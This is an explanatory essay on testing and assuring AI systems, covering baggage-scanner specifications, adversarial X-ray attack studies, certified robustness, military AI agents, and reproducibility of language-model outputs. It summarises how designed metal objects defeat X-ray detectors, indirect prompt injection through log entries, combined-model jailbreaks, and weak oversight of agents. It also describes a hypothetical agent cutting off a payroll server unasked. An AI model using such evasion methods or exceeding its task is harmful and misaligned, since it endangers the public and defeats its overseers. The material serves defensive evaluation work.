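| Outside the envelope | The software raises an alarm if it can't analyse a bag, which may happen with at most 1% of bags |

Writing the envelope shows the airport what the vendor has not promised. This one does not cover hand grenades, so the airport needs another way to find them.

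Pistols and knives have separate detection rates because a good average could hide a poor result for one of them. The false alarm limit is based on staffing. A false alarm rate of five per cent on 20,000 bags a day means 1,000 needless searches, or about 67 hours of work at four minutes each. The system must meet the detection and false alarm requirements at the same threshold, since a vendor could otherwise demonstrate high detection at a sensitive setting and few false alarms at a less sensitive one.

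The rule on changes is strict because a retrained model may still find 99% of pistols but miss different ones. The airport can keep a library of old scans, run the old and new models on it, and look at every bag they disagree on. It should hide part of the library from the vendor, who might otherwise adjust the new model to those scans.

The last row covers bags that the software can't read, for example because a block of dense metal stops the X-rays. If the software cleared these bags, smugglers would make their bags unreadable. The 1% limit is needed because a scanner that failed to read a third of bags could meet all the other requirements and still be useless.

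### What aviation authorities publish

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires either a screener or approved software to examine each image from a cabin baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically. A screener must still resolve every alarm, but if the software misses a knife and raises no alarm, no person has to look at the image.

The regulation creates three standards for such software but leaves the detailed requirements to a separate decision, so it sets no detection or false alarm rates. According to *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, by the vendor Smiths Detection, each standard requires more detection than the one before.

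The regulation gives more detail about explosives. Scanners must detect them whatever their shape, position or orientation, and must raise an alarm when an object in the bag prevents detection. The first rule covers some of the choices open to an attacker, and the second specifies behaviour outside the operating envelope. The regulation's short chapter on software for weapons and other prohibited items contains neither kind of rule. Software can hardly be expected to recognise a knife of any shape, but a requirement to recognise one at any angle would be reasonable, and the separate decision may contain it.

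Laboratories in several European countries test equipment through a programme of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* explains that a result is valid only for the configuration tested. The published lists therefore identify configurations in detail. One entry in a July 2026 list from ECAC (2026) names version 41.11.0 of a detection program made by SeeTrue, the scanners it runs on, three trays with their part numbers, and the document describing how staff should use it. Another ECAC (2026) list has separate entries for the same scanner with versions 9.04 and 9.07 of its algorithm. The British Department for Transport's *Explosive detection systems (EDS) for aviation security* also includes a public log of changes to approved configurations.

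An outsider can learn which tray an approved scanner uses but not how many knives it misses. Publishing the configurations is still useful because an examiner can compare the version at an airport with the version that passed the test.

Each country's aviation security authority decides whether to approve a product, even after it passes the ECAC test. The trade press often treats passing the test as approval. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reported that the company's software could now be used for screening in which staff look only at alarms, but ECAC states that its evaluation is not a certification. National authorities can also set requirements beyond the European standard. Passenger Terminal Today reported that the same product had to meet additional Dutch detection requirements when the Netherlands approved it in 2024.

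#### The American system

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening in the United States, keeps its detection standards classified. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, states that the standards specify the prohibited items, a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. For explosives, they also give the smallest amount that the equipment must detect and a range of densities.

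A laboratory first certifies that a new machine meets the detection requirements. The TSA then tests its reliability and maintenance needs, and finally tries it at selected airports. For the standards that GAO reviewed, it took two to seven years to get from a standard to equipment in airports, which is long enough for attackers to use a new explosive.

GAO also looked at seven assessments of explosive materials that the TSA used as the basis for its standards. In five of them, officials had not consistently documented key steps, such as how they prepared the samples. Without those records, a later examiner may be able to tell that a machine meets its standard but not whether the standard was right.

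Machines can also get worse after they pass. In 2015 and 2016 the Department of Homeland Security tested a sample of explosive trace detectors and bottle scanners from airports and found that some no longer met the requirements. Regular calibration shows only that the machines are minimally operational. GAO repeated its criticism in October 2023. Testing is difficult partly because nobody can use live explosives in a working airport, as Passenger Terminal Today noted. Image-recognition software, which these machines did not use, doesn't wear out like a sensor, but it starts to receive images unlike those in its approval test if the X-ray source ages. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make assurance conditional on new tests, at intervals or after a change.

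### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a scanner misses a share *p* of pistols. It finds any one pistol with probability 1 − *p*, and it finds *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. A tester who wants to rule out a miss rate of *p* or worse can choose *n* so that such a bad scanner would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

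| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the miss rate, so showing a miss rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. People usually call this standard "95% confidence", meaning that a scanner with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass the 299-trial test at most one time in twenty. A scanner that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, because that also depends on how many bad scanners vendors submit.

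Good scanners can also fail the test. One that misses only 0.5% of pistols, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. If the tester allows one miss, the same confidence requires 473 trials, and the scanner's chance of passing rises to 32%. A vendor may reasonably ask for a longer test that allows more misses.

A pass is weaker evidence if the vendor can resubmit the same scanner until it passes. A scanner with a miss rate of exactly 1% has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. An examiner should therefore ask for the number of attempts as well as the report on the successful one.

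The trials must also be independent, which is hard to arrange. A laboratory might scan ten pistols of different models 30 times each, in different bags. This gives 300 useful trials if misses depend mainly on how the bag is packed, but in effect only ten if they depend on the pistol model. In that case, detecting all ten pistols only rules out the possibility that the scanner misses more than about 26% of pistol models.

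Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, expect that a military AI system may need thousands of simulated missions or test cases to establish statistical confidence in it. Simulation makes that many tests practical, but the results apply only to the simulated conditions, so testers must also show that those conditions resemble real baggage screening or combat.

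### When the attacker chooses the bag

The trial-count formula holds only for bags from the same population as the test bags, so the bound does not cover a bag an attacker has chosen.

Suppose that one in a thousand ways of packing a bag hides a pistol from the scanner, and that the scanner finds pistols in all other bags. The scanner has a 74% chance of passing the 299-trial test. The airport can correctly claim a miss rate below 1% for ordinary packing, but a smuggler who knows how to hide the pistol will get through every time. Running 2,995 trials would probably expose this weakness, but probably not one a hundred times rarer.

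By the same formula, an attacker who tries packings at random needs 2,995 attempts for a 95% chance of finding one of the bad ones. That many attempts would be impractical at an airport, but a malware writer can run them automatically on his own copy of a detector. He will probably need far fewer if he uses earlier results to guide later attempts.

#### Objects that confuse X-ray detectors

In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied physical attacks on software that finds prohibited items in X-ray images, which they believed no one had done before. They designed small metal objects that, when packed in the same bag as a knife, make the software fail without covering the knife.

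They first used altered digital images to attack four detectors, with full access to each one. Two were general object detectors, and the other two, DOAM and LIM, were designed for X-ray screening. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of items found with the share of alarms that are correct, and averages the result over several kinds of knife and scissors. A perfect detector scores 100%.

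| Detector | Ordinary bags | With plain metal objects | With the attack objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23% | 61.46% | 19.20% |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92% | 53.05% | 23.33% |
| DOAM | 74.02% | 67.79% | 23.05% |
| LIM | 73.07% | 66.44% | 22.46% |

The plain metal objects, used as a control, lowered the scores by 6 to 12 percentage points, so most of the drop in scores under attack came from the design of the attack objects rather than the clutter they added.

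Liu and colleagues then made real objects, put them in bags and scanned the bags with a type of commercial machine common in stations and airports. They had designed the objects on a different model from those they tested, which made this a transfer attack. On 80 images, DOAM's score fell from 91.35% to 33.16% and Faster R-CNN's from 95.35% to 24.67%. When the objects lay at random in the bag, both detectors still scored about 76%, so the attack depends on careful packing that moving the suitcase might disturb.

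The paper calls this a successful attack on a commercial inspection system, which is an overstatement. The scanner was commercial, but the manufacturer keeps its detection software secret, so the researchers used detectors they had trained themselves. The results show that this kind of software can be vulnerable, but not how any airport product would have performed in 2023 or would perform today.

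The mAP scores also don't measure how many items a detector misses. In one variant of the attack, the researchers tried to make the detector overlook items instead of mislabelling them. DOAM missed more items under this variant than under the main attack (1,632 against 1,274), even though its mAP was higher (38.82% against 23.05%). Misses are more serious for an airport, because a knife labelled as scissors still gets the bag opened, so an airport that compared only mAP would worry more about the less serious attack.

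Liu and colleagues point out that a real attacker would still have trouble because human inspectors also check luggage. This was more reassuring when staff looked at every image. Where they look only at images that trigger an alarm, an attack that prevents the alarm also prevents the human check.

The best defence they tried was training a detector on examples of the attack. Its score on attacked images rose to 53.47%, well below its 73.49% on ordinary images. Training on a different, purely digital attack helped much less. They reported the results and defences to two companies that provide X-ray inspection and to an airport user.

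Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, argues that making a model harder to deceive often makes it less accurate, because it has to ignore some patterns that usually help. A detector trained to recognise disguised malicious network traffic, for example, may become worse at recognising the undisguised kind. In the X-ray study, the loss of accuracy was small. A simpler form of defensive training doubled DOAM's score under attack to 46.69% and lowered its score on ordinary bags by about 0.1 percentage points. A large loss is therefore not inevitable, but a buyer should repeat the ordinary detection and false alarm tests after any such training.

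### What a mathematical guarantee covers

No sample of bags can rule out a hidden weakness, so researchers have looked for proofs that cover every input in a defined set. For an image classifier, the set is usually all the images that differ only slightly from a given one.

#### Formal verification

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a specified set. For a scanner, the property might be that the alarm stays on if no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

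One simple method calculates a range of possible outputs for each unit in the network. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2*a* − *b*, where the brightness of pixel *a* lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and that of pixel *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The unit's output must lie between 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9 and 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. The verifier repeats the calculation for every unit, layer by layer, until it has a range for the final score. If the whole range lies above the alarm threshold, the software will raise an alarm for every image in the set.

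The ranges tend to become too wide because the method does not account for different units depending on the same pixels. For example, if the range of *a* is 0.2 wide, the method calculates that *a* − *a* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, although the difference is always zero. As a result, it may fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

Exact methods avoid this problem by considering cases separately. In the most common type of network, a unit passes on its sum if the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once the verifier fixes which of the two each unit does, only linear arithmetic remains. But 50 undecided units can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, and a large image model has far more than 50 units. Good verifiers can discard many combinations at once, but they may still run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

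#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with large networks because it uses only their outputs. The software makes many copies of the image and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel of each copy. It then runs the classifier on all the copies and gives the majority answer.

If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would raise the alarm, and *p* is more than half, then the majority answer can't change for any image within the distance

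*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies (negative if below the mean). With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius *R* is 0.64.

The noisy copies can be pictured as a round cloud with the original image at its centre. If a flat boundary divides "alarm" from "no alarm" and 90% of the cloud is on the alarm side, the centre must be 1.28*σ* from the boundary. Moving the image that far straight towards the boundary puts half of the cloud on each side, and any further movement would change the majority. The proof shows that with a boundary of any other shape, the image would have to move at least as far before the majority changed.

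The software can't run the classifier on every possible noisy copy, so it estimates *p* from a sample, using the trial-count formula again. If all 299 noisy copies in a sample raise the alarm, *p* is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Here the attacker can't invalidate the formula by choosing the inputs, because the defender's computer draws the noise.

#### The guarantee in a suitcase

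The distance *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers an image in which 10,000 pixels have each changed by 0.0064, a difference too small for the eye to see. It also covers a large change to one pixel.

The certified radius of 0.64 is too small to cover the addition of another object to the bag. The objects in the X-ray study took up about 1.8% of the image, or 1,600 pixels in an image of 90,000. If an object changed each of those pixels by 0.3, the distance would be 0.3 × √1,600 = 12, nearly nineteen times the certified radius. Turning the bag on its side or swapping the pistol for another model would also change the image by far more than 0.64.

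Even with a much larger radius, the software would still calculate the guarantee around the image it receives, which the scanner takes after the smuggler has packed the bag. If the packing has already caused a wrong answer, the guarantee means only that small further changes to the image won't alter that answer.

Certified robustness guarantees are useful against small disturbances, such as sensor noise, a slightly worn X-ray source, or tiny changes to the image files made by an intruder in the airport's network. A specification can require these guarantees if it states the size and kind of change they must cover. If a vendor advertises "certified robustness" without these details, the airport learns very little about how well the system would perform against smugglers.

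### Tests that adapt

In an adaptive test, the tester knows the defence and adjusts the attacks to it. A fixed test applies the same list of attacks to every system, which makes the results easy to compare but lets a developer build a defence that stops those attacks and few others.

Published defences often fail when testers adapt their attacks to them. Hoffman describes a February 2020 study in which researchers defeated 13 defences from leading conferences. The developers had tested each one against repeated attacks, so the study also showed how weak those tests were. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reported a similar pattern for language models, where most defences that had done well in fixed tests failed against attacks adjusted to them.

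Most of this evidence comes from research prototypes, and security products often combine several methods. But Hoffman also reports that researchers fooled a highly accurate commercial antivirus program after working out what its model had learned.

An adaptive test needs limits that both sides agree on beforehand if it is to be useful in a specification. The airport might give three skilled testers a copy of the software, its documentation and four weeks, and let them pack up to 200 bags. The airport also has to define what counts as success. A scanner with a 1% miss rate would miss about two pistols in 200 bags by chance, so one miss proves little. If the testers have to get the same bag through twice in a row, only one bag in 10,000 would pass by chance, assuming the errors are independent. A bag that gets through ten times in a row has almost certainly exposed a weakness.

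When the testers find such a bag, the vendor will want to retrain the software on it. Repeating the same attack afterwards would be a fixed test, and the software would probably pass. The testers therefore need time to look for a way around the repair.

If the testers find nothing in four weeks, the airport has some evidence that the system resists manipulation, but it cannot use that result to calculate a maximum success rate for attackers. Another team with a different idea might succeed on its first day. The strength of the evidence depends on the testers' skill, what they knew and how hard they tried, so their report should describe all three.

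Organisations can also miss these attacks because of how they divide the work. Kapusta and colleagues give an example in which security testers look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Each group approves what it examined, but nobody checks whether a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously. An assurance case can expose this gap because the argument that the robot is safe will include a step without supporting evidence.

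### Predicting which cases will fail

All these tests measure how often a system fails or check whether anyone can make it fail. An operator also wants to know which cases the system will get wrong. Browne and Bailey stress that current AI models are brittle at the limits of their competence, and that people find it hard to tell where those limits are.

One way to test whether a system's failures are predictable is to train a second model to predict them. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who study this problem under the name "predictable AI", call the second model an assessor. To test an AI baggage scanner, for example, the tester runs it on thousands of bags with known contents and records which threats it missed. The tester then trains the assessor on some of these records, using features such as how cluttered each bag was, and checks its predictions against the rest.

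A good assessor has two properties. It gives higher risks to the bags that the scanner really misses, and its numbers are calibrated, so that among bags to which it gives a 30% risk the scanner misses about 30%. Suppose the scanner misses 100 of 2,000 test bags that contain threats, and the assessor sorts them like this:

| Assessor's prediction | Bags | Missed by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 200 | 70 (35%) |
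| All others | 1,800 | 30 (1.7%) |

If staff search the high-risk group by hand and find every threat in it, the detection rate rises from 95% to 98.5%. Searching a random tenth of the bags would raise it to only 95.5%. The failures in this example are therefore fairly predictable, even though nobody has explained them.

However, the searches are expensive. If the assessor also rates a tenth of harmless bags as high-risk, an airport with 20,000 bags a day has about 2,000 extra searches a day, twice the number of false alarms in the specification above. Before paying for them, the airport should check whether lowering the scanner's alarm threshold would achieve the same detection rate at a lower cost.

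An assessor's success also does not show that screeners can foresee the scanner's failures. The airport could test this by showing screeners a set of bags, asking which ones the scanner will miss, and comparing their answers with the scanner's results. If the assessor predicts the misses much better than the screeners do, the scanner is predictable to anyone who has the assessor but not to screeners working without it.

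Attackers cause difficulties here too, because an assessor learns from past failures. If all of those failures happened by chance, it may rate a deliberately misleading bag as easy. Liu and colleagues tried something similar when they trained a second model to recognise images that contained attack objects. They trained it on objects made by another method and tested it on objects made by their own. It classified only 57% to 77% of the images correctly, and they concluded that it had failed to generalise.

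The reported ROC AUC is slightly more encouraging. It was between 0.965 and 0.989, so the model nearly always ranked an attacked image above an ordinary one, and its threshold was probably wrong for the new attack. But to correct the threshold, an airport would need examples of that attack, either from an adaptive test or from a smuggler it had caught.

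## AI agents in defence and cybersecurity

A baggage scanner gives one answer per bag, so a tester can run it on thousands of bags and count the mistakes. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses each step towards a goal, is harder to test because a single task may take dozens of steps. For example, a company's agent investigating an alarm from a malware detector might search the network logs, look up the suspicious file in an outside database, save a note about it and disconnect the payroll server. Nobody specified those steps in advance, and the agent may take different ones if the same alarm occurs again.

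An AI agent chooses its own sources, so testers can't list its inputs beforehand. Its tools let it change the network as well as describe it. It also keeps notes from its work, so it may handle similar alarms differently over time.

People therefore need to predict a whole sequence of actions. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) call this sequence a trajectory and treat it as the unit of behaviour. For example, a test that grades only an agent's final report would pass two runs that both correctly report a file as harmless, even if the agent cut off the payroll server for an hour in one of them to find out.

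An attacker can also manipulate an agent through the data it reads. A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it may treat a sentence that an attacker leaves in a log entry as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Checking the format of each log entry does not prevent it, because a malicious entry may be correctly formatted.

### Twenty steps at 99%

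If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets twenty steps right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Nearly one run in five would contain a mistake. For 99% of runs to be free of mistakes, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. Not every mistake ruins the task, since an agent may notice that a search returned nothing and try again.

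Errors are often not independent, because each step's output becomes an input to the next. If the agent misreads the address of an infected machine at step 3, it will probably search the wrong logs at step 4 and disconnect the wrong machine at step 12. An ambiguous order or a planted instruction can affect every step.

Dependence between mistakes can make the share of perfect runs higher or lower than the 82% expected if mistakes were independent. Suppose the agent misunderstands one order in a hundred, gets all twenty steps wrong when that happens, and makes no other mistakes. Then each step is right 99% of the time, and 99% of runs are perfect. At the other extreme, if no run contains more than one mistake, 20 × 1% = 20% of runs contain a mistake and 80% are perfect. A step accuracy of 99% is therefore compatible with anything from 80% to 99% of runs being perfect, and an imperfect run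 may contain anywhere from one to twenty mistakes.

The 99% figure may be too optimistic for the eighteenth step of a real task if testers measured each step separately, with correct inputs and an empty memory.

### Agent Network

The US military is already building agents into its command systems. On 25 June 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, announced a programme called Agent Network. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work, with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Agent Network builds on the Palantir command software that underpins the department's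 Maven Smart System, and on agent-coordination software from a newer company, Lumbra.

The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It also said that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, that commanders remain in charge of every decision, and that the programme will uphold American legal and ethical obligations. The announcement contains no error rates or test criteria and names nobody outside the department who will check the results. The department also did not say whether software that only recommends targets must pass the realistic tests against adapting adversaries that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such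 agents.

The promise about human decisions covers less than it seems to, because a commander who picks one of three options has not chosen which reports the agents read or which options they left out. If she takes twenty minutes to check the evidence behind each option, she gives up most of the speed the department wants from the system.

### Where the assurance breaks down

Richard and colleagues cite Agent Network as a reason to ask how much confidence existing tests can justify. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents on testing military AI and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies. They counted a practice only if the document described what it examined, at what stage and by what criterion. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, which gave eight assumptions in four groups. For three of the groups, they formulated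 ten claims that a developer could try to support instead.

| Group | What established tests assume | Claims a developer could try to support |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes; they know the inputs; the set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | The agent has a bounded mission; evaluators can recognise a bad sequence behind an acceptable answer; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen |
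| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process; evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change; the objective stays fixed | Testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation; they can find its cause and judge whether it was warranted; corrections reach all the affected memory in time |
| Composability | A component's behaviour in tests is a reliable guide to its behaviour in the assembled system | Testers have measured how the assembly departs from its parts; they can observe the messages between agents; they can trace failures to their origin; they can detect abilities or goals that only the assembly has |
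| Supervisability | A human operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | None |

According to Richard and colleagues, agents weaken all eight assumptions, which undermines the argument in the assurance case rather than its evidence. Suppose that in March an agent keeps an accurate picture of the ships around a naval task group in 500 exercises. That result is still true in August, but concluding that the picture will be accurate then requires an argument that the August agent resembles the March one. This argument fails if the agent has spent the five months storing notes and connecting to new sensors, although the test report may still satisfy every procedural requirement.

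A system of AI agents can fail even when each agent does its own task well. In one of the paper's scenarios, a planning agent assigns supply, strike and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions for the same forces, so the fault appears only when the plans are combined. The paper also cites an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from a combination of two models 43% of the time, although each model alone complied with less than 3% of such requests. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows that testing two models separately can miss what they will do together.

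Testing is unsettled even for the models inside the agents, and in July 2026 AI developers disclosed failures in their own cyber evaluations.

Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses by comparing the properties of agents with published descriptions of test methods, most of which predate agents. They did not test any agents. Classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. The dozen experts they interviewed came from their own contacts. Many of the remedies they discuss appear only in preprints, and nobody has tried them in military command.

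They also did not assess supervisability. Doing so would require experiments on human operators, and researchers cannot judge whether an officer trusts an agent too much until they have measured how well the agent performs. The omission is reasonable but important, because the promise that commanders remain in charge depends on supervisability. The paper does describe how supervision could fail. An agent that continuously reassigns units produces the most proposals when fighting is most intense, so officers then have the least time to review each one. This makes a high approval rate hard to interpret, since it could mean that the agent is reliable or that approval has become routine. The authors recommend recording when officers reject a proposal and why.

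#### How safe is safe enough?

The ten claims concern whether testers can measure a property, and the paper leaves the military authority to decide what value is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), researchers at the AI Now Institute, object to leaving that question open. They argue that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering but dropped the risk limits that made those terms meaningful. They cite, for example, the upper bound of 100 deaths a year per million people that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr recommended for nuclear power. They want military AI to meet established limits of this kind, set by elected representatives and regulators rather than technologists.

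The two papers are compatible, because tests could measure a system's performance and a public limit could determine whether that performance is good enough. But a limit on deaths is hard to apply to a planning agent, because its mistakes harm people only through what commanders then do. A limit on a particular kind of bad recommendation would be easier to test.

### Four narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that documented methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave. They think narrower claims will be possible if the methods mature. In one of their scenarios, an agent tracks military units across a region and continuously proposes new assignments. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another reassigns the unit that screens the main force, an hour before an attack, and leaves the force exposed. A conventional tester might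 put both in the class "unit reassignment" and test only one of them.

#### A bounded mission

The developer could claim only that the agent gives useful advice about supply and maintenance units in one region, with at most 200 units and working communications (these limits are invented). Staff would handle combat units themselves. This is an operating envelope, an idea the paper borrows from automated driving, where developers state the roads, speeds and weather they designed a car for. War is harder to describe in advance, partly because an enemy can deliberately push the agent outside its envelope, for example by jamming communications.

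#### Correctness over the whole sequence

Suppose the agent makes a sound recommendation to send a supply unit north, but the log shows that it used a three-day-old readiness report and ignored a newer one. An evaluator who grades the whole sequence of steps would fail the run, because the recommendation was sound only by luck and the same error could lead to a bad one next time.

People can't read every log, so some developers use a second language model as a judge, but such judges are unreliable. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false positive rate by up to 90%. They would use these judges to pick out runs for closer study but not to certify a system.

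#### Constraints at run time

A separate program can check each proposal before it reaches the commander and block any that would move a combat unit. It would block the second proposal whatever reasons the agent gave.

The checker can enforce only precise rules, such as "do not move screening units". "Do not weaken the main force" is too vague for it to enforce. If the agent sends the screening unit's fuel trucks elsewhere, it may leave the main force as exposed as if it had moved the unit, without breaking the rule against moving it.

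#### Measured variation between runs

Testers can run the agent many times on the same situation, with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and count how often its advice is acceptable. They should report the results for each situation separately, because an agent with a good average can still fail often in one situation, just as a scanner with a 95% detection rate can miss every weapon of one kind.

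With all four claims, the commander has an agent that advises on a limited subject, has a known rate of bad advice in tested situations, and is strictly blocked from making a few serious errors. An examiner could check this, though it is much less than the announcement of Agent Network suggests.

### Why approval needs an expiry date

Military testers usually approve a particular version of a system and test it again when someone declares a change. An agent's memory can change its behaviour without any such declaration. In the naval scenario, the officer who comes on watch inherits the agent's picture of the sea, which mixes real observations with guesses it stored during earlier watches, and can't tell them apart. The software version hasn't changed since approval, so nothing triggers a new test.

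Freezing the agent's memory would keep the evidence valid, but the agent could then no longer carry its picture of the situation from one watch to the next, which is part of its purpose. The alternative is to let approval expire unless somebody renews it. It could expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the agent gains a new data source or its behaviour changes by more than a stated amount.

Richard and colleagues describe a way to check for such a shift. The operator keeps a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically gives it a sample of the live agent's inputs. If the live agent and the copy disagree more often than two runs of the copy do, accumulated memory may be the cause. Medical device manufacturers can have a limited range of changes approved in advance. Under a similar rule for agents, a routine data feed would not require a full new test each time.

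A fixed expiry date for an agent's approval is crude, but it forces a new test even when monitoring has detected no change. Good monitoring could in principle replace the date, but nobody has yet established how large a change should trigger a new test. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline may also miss a slow decline, and an enemy who knows the threshold can try to stay below it. The approval should name the person responsible for acting when it lapses, because a unit in the middle of an operation has a strong incentive to keep using the agent.

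### Why a replayed decision may come out differently

After a bad recommendation, an examiner might want to rerun the agent on its logged inputs to see whether it makes the same recommendation. The agent may recommend something different, even if the model hasn't changed.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token and normally draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores. With random sampling switched off (a "temperature" of zero), it always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same input ought to produce the same text. In practice, the text often differs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

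Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its chips split up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change the rounding in the calculations for the examiner's request, even though no information passes between the requests. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a chip repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result each time, which counts against the common explanation that results vary because parallel processors finish in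 an unpredictable order.

When two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding differences can reverse their order. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal traffic. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but the two texts diverged quickly after the first mismatch. In an agent, that mismatch could change which database it searches.

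#### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab proposed adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted this method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 50 trials of a single prompt at varying batch sizes. The ordinary mode produced three or four different outputs, depending on the software component used, while the new mode produced one. In a harder test with prompts of different lengths, the ordinary mode produced as many as 18 different outputs.

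The fixed order prevents chips from using some of their fastest methods. LMSYS reports a slowdown of 61.5% in the original work and an average of 34.35% in its own version. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's output fell by 24% to 36% when every request used the repeatable mode. They also found that a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower method.

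Their own system generates text at full speed and then checks it in fixed-size blocks. If a token does not match, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there. In the same test, it produced 911 tokens a second. *CoRun* (August 2026) instead pads requests so that the server always handles them in a repeatable shape, which lets it keep most of the faster methods.

Output also varies for reasons other than batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips affect it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (September 2026) examined requests that ran alone, which ruled out batching, and traced the differences to servers that reuse stored calculations from earlier prompts. LMSYS had switched this reuse off in its speed tests, so its figures omit part of the slowdown. Fixing the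 random seed makes the random draws repeatable but leaves the numerical differences in place, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

For an audit, the operator must run the agent in repeatable mode when it makes the original decision. If the examiner switches this mode on only for the investigation, the agent will give the same answer every time, but that may not be the answer the commander saw. Gond and colleagues let users choose repeatable output for individual requests, so a military operator could accept the overhead when an agent proposes targets and leave the mode off for routine summaries. The log should record the model version, the hardware and the software settings.

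An agent's sources may change between a decision and a later replay of it. A recording tool can store every answer the agent received from its databases and other tools, and supply those answers again during the replay. This reproduces the recorded run, but it doesn't show how the agent would behave with live sources.

If the operator did not use the repeatable mode, the examiner can still run the agent on the recorded situation 100 times. If the bad recommendation appears in 60 runs, the agent has a systematic fault. If it never appears, the examiner can't tell whether the original recommendation was a rare error, with a probability of up to about 3%, or depended on something missing from the log.

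## Does openness to audit help attackers?

In a lawsuit that ended in 2020, the Dutch government would not tell the judges how its fraud detection software scored people, because citizens who knew could change their behaviour to avoid it. A border agency or an airport could say the same about smugglers. Written out in full, this objection to audits has four premises:

1. An audit requires somebody to record information about the system and disclose it.
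2. The information reaches attackers.
3. Better-informed attackers succeed more often.
4. The extra harm they do exceeds what scrutiny gains.

If all four premises are true, an operator who wants to stop attackers should resist audits. The argument also depends on "information" meaning the same thing in every line. Often it doesn't, because an examiner may need different facts from the ones an attacker wants.

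### What examiners need and attackers want

The claim about recording is sound, because nobody can audit a system without records. The claim about disclosure is weaker, because examiners have to see the records but the public doesn't, and some techniques let examiners check a system without seeing all of it.

| Information | What an examiner can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training records of officers who confirm face matches | Whether untrained officers confirm matches | Almost nothing |
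| False alarm rates for men and women | Whether the system treats them equally | Very little |
| Detection rate for each kind of weapon | Whether the scanner has a gap | Which weapon to carry |
| Names on a watchlist | Whether the police had grounds to add each person | Whether he is on it |
| The model's weights | Whether a systematic search finds failures | The means to prepare a white-box attack |

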